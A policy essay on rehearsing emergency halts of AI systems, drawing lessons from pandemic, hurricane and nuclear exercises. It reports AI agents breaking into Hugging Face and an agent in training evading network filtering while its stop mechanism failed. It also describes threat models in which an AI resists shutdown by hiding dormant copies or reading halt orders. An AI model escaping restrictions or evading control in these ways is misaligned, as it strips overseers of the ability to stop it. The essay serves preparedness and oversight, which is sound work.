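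It is unclear how much of this progress is due to rules. Baroness Anderson said that Pegasus came out of one of Hallett's recommendations, and promised a Tier 1 exercise with published findings every year. But the exercise also took place while ministers, officials and voters remembered a pandemic that had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and that memory alone might have been enough to bring about the progress. A harder test of the rules will come when another emergency needs the same staff, as preparations for a no-deal Brexit did in 2019, and the Cabinet Office has to decide whether to postpone the yearly exercise.

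### The House of Lords committee's verdict

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee examined the wider system in 2026. In *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November, it concluded that the government "appears complacent" and that the UK is underprepared. It found that existing plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time, although several could happen together or set each other off. It also counted dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected to the others.

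The evaluators of Cygnus had made a similar complaint about pandemic plans, and the new arrangements have added more plans. The committee and the government disagree about whether the arrangements also connect these plans to each other. In a progress report on its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2026) said "we have built the plan" and promised to maintain momentum. It listed five Chief Resilience Officers for local resilience forums among its achievements. England has 38 of these forums.

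The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's remedies were mainly about who is responsible. It wanted a Cabinet minister whose only job is resilience, a senior civil servant to support them, and a yearly statement to Parliament by the prime minister in person. It also wanted local resilience forums to have legal status and dependable funding. The list of key recommendations in *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also includes a single national strategy with measurable objectives, under which officials would regularly test national, regional and local plans.

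A dedicated minister would have helped in 2019, when no minister was responsible for asking what the paused work would leave unfinished. But that minister would still have needed money from the Treasury and guidance from the health department, and Cabinet ministers without large budgets often lose arguments over such requests.

The committee went further than Hallett by recommending a legal duty on companies, public bodies and services to carry out routine stress tests. This would address a known weakness: businesses run most of the food supply and much of social care, but currently take part in national exercises largely by invitation. The duty would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company held a test. It is harder to check whether the company fixed the problems the test exposed, and a firm that fears a penalty may design a test it is sure to pass.

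None of this is law. The committee also thought the government's "legislative programme is not keeping pace" with the problems it had found (quoted in Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The report was less than three weeks old at the beginning of December, too recent for anyone to judge its effect.

### American law: a duty to track

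The United States put its rules into law much earlier, in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, which is the basis for FEMA's national exercise programme. The Act requires the exercises to be as realistic as practicable, with prompt after-action reports and plans to bring the lessons quickly into future operations. It also requires a "remedial action management program", under which FEMA must analyse exercises and real disasters, circulate the lessons, track what is done about them and look for long-term trends.

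The Act is stronger on paper than Britain's voluntary guidance, but it only requires FEMA to track corrective actions. If a state, a city or another federal department is responsible for an action, FEMA can lawfully list it as unfinished for years. Thirteen years after the Act, the report on Crimson Contagion still contained recommendations that were assigned to no one.

FEMA has also struggled to track corrective actions. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency had completed after-action reviews for fewer than a third of the disasters since January 2017, and that it had no formal system for tracking corrective actions across the country. The audit covered real disasters, so it does not directly show what happened to findings from exercises. But the Act treats the two together, and FEMA is unlikely to have tracked lessons from exercises well if it had no national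 system for those from disasters. The period included Harvey, Irma and Maria, three very destructive hurricanes in 2017, and many of the staff who would have written the reviews were probably busy with the recovery. British officials gave a similar reason for not finishing their own work.

### FEMA after the cuts of 2025

Tracking lessons takes staff, and The Lens reported that about 2,000 of FEMA's 6,100 employees left between January and late August 2025. More than 100 employees had been moved to help recruit immigration officers. President Trump had suggested abolishing the agency. Its acting head, David Richardson, had no experience of emergency management, although the 2006 Act requires the administrator to have a background in it. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, required her signature on disaster spending above $100,000, which led to a backlog of contracts.

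Nearly 200 FEMA employees signed a letter warning Congress that the administration was undoing safeguards created after Katrina, and the agency put some of them on leave. Samantha Montano, an emergency management researcher who had worked on the recovery in New Orleans, thought FEMA had improved a great deal in twenty years but that the improvement stopped abruptly in January 2025. She and the signatories openly opposed the cuts, so their predictions deserve some caution. The large number of staff departures is easier to verify.

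The grant rules on submitting after-action reports and improvement plans remained in force after the staff left, so a state can keep submitting these documents even if no one still at FEMA has time to read them.

Montano worried most that only a handful of people know how to make FEMA act quickly in a crisis, and that most of them seemed to have left. Murphy had a similar worry about New Orleans. The trains and aircraft of 2008 had depended on agreements between the city and federal agencies, and he feared that this kind of progress could be lost once the federal employees who understood it had left.

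## What rehearsals of an AI halt exist, and who would have to act on their findings?

The best evidence about how an AI halt would go comes from real halts in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, twice paused training of its models, and the US government made OpenAI's rival Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. These halts exposed gaps that an exercise could have revealed earlier. A company can close most of the gaps in its own systems. It is often unclear who would be responsible for closing gaps outside the company, and neither California's AI safety law nor the EU's AI Act requires anyone to rehearse a halt.

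A halt can happen at three levels. A company may stop its own training runs or models, a government may order a company to withdraw a model, or a society may have to carry on without AI services it relies on. Rehearsing one level reveals little about the others. For example, engineers who practise ending a training run don't learn whether a hospital would cope if the finished model became unavailable.

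### A company stops its own models

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and announced stricter monitoring in August. Fortune (2026) reported that under the new procedure an automatic system would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they would have to pause the run immediately.

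About a month later, the half of this procedure meant to stop a run failed. On 20 September an agent in training, which should have seen only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, roughly two hours later than the August procedure allowed.

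OpenAI was lucky that the agent was only trying to answer a research question. The company could have found the fault more safely by triggering an alert on a harmless run and timing how long the run took to end, much as the river town tested its generator. That kind of drill also tests the people who respond to alerts. Whoever acknowledged the real alert may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, though this is only a guess.

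OpenAI quickly abandoned the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had written its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had then attacked the system again.

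Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so most of the paused work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

British officials took far longer over the lessons of Cygnus. OpenAI owned the faulty system, could pay for the repair and needed nobody's permission. It also had a strong motive after two public embarrassments in three months. But it judged its own repair while every day of the pause delayed its work. It will probably have more chances to find out whether the repair holds, since it expects to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

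OpenAI now has a central system for stopping models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the models also stop if the system itself fails. That safeguard matters because a failure in September left the run going. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to notice an alert, argue about it and decide, so only a drill that starts with the alert would measure the whole delay. The system is also for research work, so its speed does not indicate how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model from its customers.

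Anthropic took a different view of pausing that summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary while its safeguards held. That argument leaves open how fast Anthropic could stop if it had to. A company can rehearse a halt without believing that it needs one.

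### A government orders a withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, described it as a complete loss of public access.

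Both descriptions could be right. If Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, it could obey only by switching the models off for everyone. Officials and Anthropic's staff could have discovered that in a tabletop exercise if someone there had known how customers sign up.

The halt succeeded in the narrow sense that Anthropic withdrew the models. But it was an easy test, because the company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer, which reports that view in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the actual system arbitrary and suspected that officials were motivated more by a feud with Anthropic than by safety. The episode gives little idea of what would happen if a company refused to comply or asked a court to suspend the order.

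The legal power to order a halt is also uncertain. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order did not create compulsory licensing and could not lawfully have done so without a statute authorizing it. Export controls do rest on a statute, but they concern foreigners' access and may be poorly suited to stopping a model that is endangering people inside the United States.

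Officials have instead dealt with companies one at a time. Later in June, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" without clear rules. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. Hospitals, data-centre owners and state governments can hardly practise their part in the framework without seeing it.

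Politicians have proposed clearer powers. Stan describes three measures:

| Measure | Who would control the halt | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran | The Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a dangerous system slowed or shut down | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Senator Kennedy | The companies | Blocked by Senator Paul |
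| Executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom | Not settled; state officials must "advance" a kill switch for frontier models | Signed on 18 September |

Newsom's order also requires state officials to check regularly that the switch works. According to Stan, neither congressional bill requires such checks. But the officials do not run the models, so they would need the companies' cooperation to test the switch realistically.

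Experts have a more basic objection to all such switches, which is that an order to the developer might stop only some copies of a model. Companies run large models in data centres around the world, and the developer may not control all of them. Engineers also design these data centres so that no single failure can stop the service. An exercise could establish how many other companies would have to act, if the organisers invited them.

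American officials have already rehearsed other AI emergencies with companies. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise on a security incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise that September and published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. This was better follow-up than most of the pandemic and hurricane exercises received, but it was also easier, because CISA could write the playbook itself and companies' participation is voluntary. The exercises concerned attacks and security failures, so they would not have settled who may order a company to switch off a model.

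### People manage without AI services

Short outages give some idea of life without AI. On 4 March 2026 a scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced the computing capacity available to several models. OpenAI (2026) reported that some requests failed or took longer than usual for about 30 minutes. Most of these were automated requests from other companies' software. Most organisations can wait half an hour and try again, so the incident is a poor guide to a halt that lasts for weeks.

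The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, but it was a mild test in that it removed two models while others stayed on the market. Many customers could presumably move to an older or rival model. If a government halted several companies' models at once in a wider emergency, customers might have nothing comparable to switch to.

Suppose the river town's council now uses an AI service to sort emergency calls during a flood, and has moved half its call-takers to other jobs. Calls would queue during a half-hour failure, but in a three-week halt the council would need those people back, and some would have forgotten the old procedure or never learned it. The town could find this out in one evening by switching the service off and having the remaining staff sort practice calls by hand.

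The results would matter to whoever decides on a halt as well as to the town. An official who does not know which emergency services depend on a model may hesitate, as states did over closing schools in Crimson Contagion, or may order a halt that does more damage than it prevents.

### Who would own the findings?

The table lists four findings that a halt exercise could plausibly produce.

| Possible finding | Who could close the gap | What could keep it open |
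|---|---|---|
| A training run continues after the order to stop | The company | Pressure to resume quickly, with no outsider checking the repair |
| Two departments each think the other can order a halt | The president or Congress | Neither may have taken part |
| Copies of a model keep running in data centres that its developer does not control | The developer and the data-centre owners, through their contracts | Each can wait for the other |
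| A council cannot sort emergency calls without its AI service | The council, if it has the money | Nobody told the council about the exercise |

The gap inside the company is the most likely to close, because one organisation has both the problem and the means to solve it. The data-centre gap looks much like the missing buses in New Orleans, and the council is in much the same position as the British care homes that never saw the findings of Exercise Cygnus.

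### Do the laws require drills?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents. It does not require them to rehearse a halt. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law defines these mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. It also counts a model that deceives its developer in order to escape control, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A stop mechanism that failed in a drill would probably not qualify, so the developer could leave the fault unfixed without having to report it.

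New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could ask each year whether a company had tested its halt procedure, although the question would matter more if the company had promised to test it.

After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions, Mackenzie Arnold, head of US policy at the research institute LawAI, argued that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for compulsory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and "well-defined government response capabilities". Investigators with those powers could ask for the records of past drills, but only after a serious incident.

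One provision of SB 53 could make drills compulsory. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that promised in its framework to test its halt procedure every three months would be legally required to do so. Few promises are that definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 per cent in that assessment, three times the median.

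It may also matter which document contains the promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations, while a separate *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A promise to hold drills might be harder to enforce if OpenAI made it only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities a clearer role. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For high-risk uses, such as some systems that screen job applicants, the Act also calls for a stop button or similar way for a person to halt the system safely. The Act does not require anyone to rehearse a withdrawal requested by the Commission, or to show that organisations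 using the model could manage without it.

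## What should be done differently with the findings of an AI halt rehearsal?

Before an AI halt rehearsal begins, its organisers should agree who will repair the gaps it exposes, how the repairs will be funded, and what will happen if a gap stays open. After the hurricane and pandemic exercises, officials addressed these questions late or not at all. There seems to be no published account of a government carrying out repairs after a national halt exercise, so most of this advice is inferred from other emergencies. Nuclear power stations are a closer match to an AI halt than hurricanes are.

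### What carries over

Findings about authority, money and ownership deserve the most trust, because participants can check them during the exercise. They are also the most likely to remain unresolved, because resolving them requires the consent of people who did not take part. Both conclusions come from a handful of exercises, and applying them to AI is an extrapolation, but the reasoning does not depend on the kind of emergency. If two ministries each believe that the other has the authority to order a halt, they will lose time whether the model is attacking a power grid or giving dangerous medical advice.

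Some early AI exercises fit this pattern. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four tabletop exercises that the research institute RAND began in spring 2025, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones and other connected machines killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected machines. They judged that the government was bad at doing this and would depend on the companies that make and operate the machines. They also wanted to know which infrastructure to disconnect first, but nobody had a good list.

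Those gaps would also matter in an ordinary cyberattack. The RAND report sets out seven capabilities and five plans that would help, but none has an owner, a budget or a deadline. RAND had no power to assign these, just as the organisers of Event 201 could not assign them for their own recommendations.

### What is different about AI

Private companies would have to make many of the repairs, and they would also lose money in a halt. A company has good reason to fix a stop mechanism that has embarrassed it, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but probably has less reason to make itself easier for a government to stop.

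Officials may not be able to tell whether a company has done the work. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials had to rely on a fictional developer's own account of its model's risks. The state had funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. One suggestion was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

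American nuclear power stations are also privately operated and could endanger people living nearby. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), FEMA charges fees for preparing and evaluating the exercises on which a licence depends, and for any repeat exercise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) tells its inspectors to watch the main exercise and review how the operator has dealt with weaknesses found in drills. AI developers in the United States have no comparable operating licence, so a government would have to impose such duties in another way, for example through a supply contract or a new law.

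Publicity is also riskier for a halt rehearsal than for a hurricane exercise, because an attacker could exploit a published flaw in the halt system, and so could an AI system that resists being stopped. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that such a system might leave dormant copies on many devices and return when the authorities relax their measures. A published report naming the servers that a halt order does not reach would show the system where to put those copies.

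Those servers need to be found early. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, but leaves open whether one is feasible after the system has spread to personal computers. Theft could cause a similar problem, because a developer's stop button does not work on a stolen copy. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, want governments to help protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

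Few findings need this secrecy. Publishing that a council has forgotten how to sort emergency calls by hand would tell an attacker little, and it would let residents press for a repair. Even repairs to secret flaws may be worth publicising. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures might deter an AI system from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of succeeding. This is speculative, but announcing a completed repair has little downside.

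### How quickly findings go out of date

The model in a halt exercise may be obsolete before the evaluators finish their report. "Time horizons", which measure how difficult a task an AI model can manage, are one way to picture this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines them by the time a human expert would need. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The model is usually several times faster than the expert, so its horizon is not the length of time it can work unattended.

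Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 3.6). The table shows this growth over some intervals from the earlier exercises.

| Interval | Months | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| HHS writes its report on Crimson Contagion | About 4 | About 2-fold |
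| Britain's limit for publishing a report on a Tier 1 exercise | 12 | About 10-fold |
| Hurricane Pam to Hurricane Katrina | 13 | About 12-fold |
| Exercise Cygnus to Covid-19 | 39 | About 1,800-fold |

These figures illustrate how much could change between a rehearsal and an emergency, but they are not forecasts. For example, the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for a public model is about 27 hours. Multiplying that by 1,800, the last of these figures, gives nearly 50,000 hours, or more than 20 years of one person's full-time work, and nobody has test tasks that long.

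Small errors in the doubling time also compound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of analysing the data moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Over 39 months, however, a doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter would turn 1,800 into roughly 900 or 4,200. The doublings are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

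The test tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Naam compared extrapolated horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Time horizons also don't directly measure whether a model could evade a halt.

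Even specialists find the pace of AI progress hard to judge. Cotra guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November the longest horizon was 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, which was not far from the original guess.

The practical point holds despite all these doubts, because it requires only that change be rapid, whatever the exact rate. Some findings depend on what the model can do, such as "staff can end the run before the agent does any damage", and these may be wrong within months. Others depend on people and laws, such as "no minister has the power to order a halt", and a better model will not change them. Evaluators should mark which kind each finding is, and owners should re-test those that depend on the model whenever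 a new model or data centre comes into use, without waiting for the next annual exercise.

### What to agree before the exercise

No single party was responsible for the buses in Pam, and a small travel bill delayed the follow-up. Each organisation in a halt exercise should therefore name one person in advance who is responsible for its gaps and has the authority to act on them. The organisers also need a small reserve for quick repairs, held in a budget that does not expire a few weeks after the exercise. Companies can pay for repairs to their own systems, as nuclear operators do.

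Participants should also know what counts as an emergency. The European officials spent part of their exercises debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and Shamir and colleagues list agreeing on thresholds in advance as one of the priorities for preparation.

Agreeing on what happens if a gap stays open is harder. Nobody lost anything in 2019 when the guidance for British care homes stopped, at least until the pandemic. American nuclear regulation offers a stronger model. Under an NRC rule, if the agency finds emergency preparedness inadequate, it allows four months for repairs and then decides whether to shut the reactor or take some other action. The four-month limit remains in the current eCFR text.

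A 1983 federal appeals court ruling, *County of Rockland v. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Second Circuit), describes the response to an emergency exercise at Indian Point, a nuclear power station in Buchanan, New York. The exercise took place in March 1982, and in June FEMA reported 34 deficiencies in the plans for protecting people nearby. In August the commission started a 120-day period to correct them. Federal agencies, the state, three counties and the two utilities formed five task forces, which had resolved 29 of the 34 deficiencies by December.

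Four of the remaining deficiencies existed because Rockland County had no plan of its own. The fifth, similar to a problem in New Orleans, was that Westchester County had no contract with its bus drivers to work in a nuclear emergency. National Guard soldiers could drive instead, but mobilising them would take four or five hours. The commissioners voted 3–2 to take no action. They reasoned that the work was going well, that a major accident in the meantime was very unlikely and that bus drivers had not shirked in past emergencies. The court upheld the decision.

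Nobody can know how many of the 29 repairs would have happened without the deadline, but six months after FEMA's report is fast compared with the response to Cygnus. The rule's weakness was that the regulator had threatened drastic action and did not want to take it once most of the work was done. Even so, the commissioners had to vote, give reasons and defend them in court, which no British minister had to do over the care homes.

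A milder penalty would be easier to impose. An AI developer could keep running its existing models but could not release a more capable one until an outside witness had seen the re-test succeed. This limit should cover only gaps that the developer can close, because holding up a product when two ministries cannot agree would be unfair and probably ineffective. For gaps inside government, the responsible minister could be required to explain the delay to parliament.

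### What to do with the findings afterwards

After Crimson Contagion, HHS listed simple fixes alongside the need for new factories, and Britain's pandemic strategy had to wait for the slowest part of its programme. Evaluators of a halt exercise could avoid both problems by sorting the findings within days by who can fix each one and how long the fix will take. They should send any finding that one organisation can fix within a month straight to that organisation, before anyone drafts the full report.

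Every repair then needs a re-test date. FEMA's *Notification of Level 1 Finding (Corrected)* (2024) describes a small case in which the re-test happened quickly. On 9 May 2024, a hospital and an ambulance service in Missouri held a drill for treating people contaminated by a nuclear accident. Their radiation meters lacked the stickers showing the correct range of readings, and the calibration certificates belonged to other instruments. FEMA identified the state emergency agency as responsible. On 17 June the agency brought the meters to FEMA's regional staff, who checked them, and FEMA closed the finding a week later. The problem was easy to fix, with one agency responsible and little expense, but many of the quick repairs after Crimson Contagion were easy too.

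Some gaps will cost more to close than they seem to be worth. The owner of such a gap should sign a decision to accept the risk, so that nobody leaves it open by default. Because AI changes quickly, a review after six or twelve months makes more sense than one after three years.

An independent reviewer can stand in for the public on the few findings that must stay secret. British care homes could not object to the lessons of Cygnus because they had never seen them. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research suggests how such a reviewer might work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it unprecedented access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR published its conclusions, but the public version left out some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk.

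Outsiders therefore learned what METR thought but could not fully check its reasoning. That is still much better than hearing only from the company. A reviewer of halt exercises would need firmer terms than an invitation, because a company that dislikes the conclusions might not invite the reviewer back. The reviewer should have a right to see every finding and to publish how many are overdue, even if the details stay secret.

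### An invented national halt exercise

Suppose a country holds a two-day functional exercise in March. In the scenario, an AI model has started copying itself without permission, and the government orders its developer to stop every copy. The organisers have already set aside £1 million for quick repairs by public bodies. The developer has agreed not to release its next model if a gap that it can close is still open after 120 days. The evaluators report five findings.

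| Finding | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless training run continues for 50 minutes after the order to stop | The developer's head of infrastructure | Two weeks |
| The interior and technology ministries each think the other may order a halt | The head of the prime minister's office | One month |
| A data-centre company keeps running copies because its contract does not require it to stop | The developer's chief lawyer | 120 days |
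| Eighty councils cannot sort emergency calls without the model | The minister for local government | Six months |
| The developer sends the halt order over a network that the model can read (secret) | The developer's head of security | 120 days |

The training run is the easiest to fix. Engineers find that the monitoring system lacks permission to end runs, and they correct this in two days. In a witnessed re-test in April, a run stops in three minutes. In September the developer moves its training to a new data centre, which triggers another re-test. The stop fails because nobody has copied the permission across, and the engineers fix it that afternoon. Without the September re-test, the official list would still have shown the gap as closed.

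The dispute between the ministries is only half settled. Within a week the prime minister decides that the interior minister will give the order, but government lawyers then report that no law requires a company to obey it. Passing one will take at least a year. Three companies promise in writing to comply in the meantime, but a fourth refuses.

The data-centre company does not want to interrupt paying customers and says it will sign a new contract when its competitors do. By day 100 the developer, worried about the launch of its next model, threatens to take its business elsewhere, and the data-centre company signs. In the re-test, every copy there stops within ten minutes.

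The river town is one of the 80 councils. It spends £30,000 from the reserve on retraining call-takers, then switches the AI service off for an evening and copes. At that price the reserve covers 33 councils, and the other 47 would need £1.41 million that the finance ministry will not provide. The minister for local government signs a decision to accept the risk for a year. The minister assumes a 2 per cent chance of a long halt and an avoidable loss of £40 million, so the expected loss is £800,000, less than the training would cost. By the review date the councils rely on the model for more of their work, and the estimated loss has doubled. The expected loss is now £1.6 million, more than the cost of the training, so the minister funds it.

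The fix for the secret finding, a separate network for halt orders, will take ten months to build. On day 120 the independent reviewer announces that one serious finding is overdue, without describing it. The developer should now delay its next model, but a foreign rival is about to release a similar one. The government lets the developer go ahead, provided that staff at each data centre can cut the power by hand after a telephone call. The reviewer announces that a waiver has been granted and that it expires in six months. As at Indian Point, the gap stays open when closing it on time would require a large sacrifice, but the public knows who made the decision and when to ask about it again.

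### Objections

Exercises cost money, and a drill that interrupts a real service also inconveniences its users. If the chance of a major halt is 1 per cent a year, a national programme costing £5 million a year would have to reduce the damage from a halt by £500 million to pay for itself, and whether it would is a guess. But organisers can start with cheaper exercises, since a conversation is enough to produce many of the findings about authority. RAND's exercises took two hours and involved at least ten participants, who did not have to prepare.

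False confidence is a more serious worry. An annual halt exercise could reassure a minister as easily as the board set up after Cygnus reassured Matt Hancock. Publishing the number of failed and overdue re-tests would help by drawing attention to what is still broken. The problem would remain, though, because engineers who stop a cooperative model in a drill learn little about stopping one that resists.

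Repeated exercises can also train people for the wrong emergency, as Britain's focus on influenza did. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as many AI agents competing for resources faster than people can intervene, from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. Automatic circuit-breakers suit accidents because they cut the connection and allow a quick restart, much as a stock exchange suspends trading. A system that deliberately resists control requires step-by-step escalation, and a quick restart could let it back in. Staff who had practised only for accidents might therefore respond wrongly to deliberate resistance.

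Organisers should vary the scenarios, and AI developers could supply some of them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method to AI, tracing how a failure of control could lead to harm. It suggests that developers share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises.

A halt exercise might alarm the public. Players in two of the four RAND exercises worried about panic, and some feared that people would start destroying machines. Nuclear exercises suggest that organizers can still be open with the public. *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, an announcement of a 2026 exercise, invited residents to a public meeting on the preliminary findings and said the final report would be available to them after about 120 days. People have had decades to get used to nuclear drills, though, and a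 first AI exercise might cause more concern.

The RAND players also objected that shutdown switches in many connected products could threaten security and civil rights, since whoever controls the switches could misuse them. Better publicity would not answer that objection. This risk of misuse is a reason to rehearse the limits on the shutdown power as well as its use, for example by having a player issue an unlawful order and seeing whether anyone refuses it.

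Companies and the US government had already halted AI systems several times by late 2026, so the objection that a halt is too unlikely to prepare for applies only to a large national halt. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies build AI agents into more systems. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), argues that even a government that favours innovation over regulation needs to prepare, partly because the danger is so uncertain. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, points out that laws on reporting incidents are not a plan for responding to them. A national halt may still be unlikely, so it seems sensible to start with company drills and short tabletop exercises, which would also be useful in smaller incidents.

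Others object that a halt would do too much harm to ever be worth ordering. Gruetzemacher accepts that the harm could be extreme, since losing digital infrastructure might break supply chains and losing power could cut off life-support equipment. But he argues that preparation, such as securing food and medicine, reduces this harm, and that leaders are more likely to order a halt when they need one if they expect the damage to be manageable.

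Rehearsals may also make unnecessary halts more likely. They would make an arbitrary order easier to carry out, and some critics already considered the withdrawal of Anthropic's models arbitrary. Some exercises should therefore begin with a false alarm. Evaluators could record whether anyone questions the evidence before ordering the halt, and how long it takes to restore the services.
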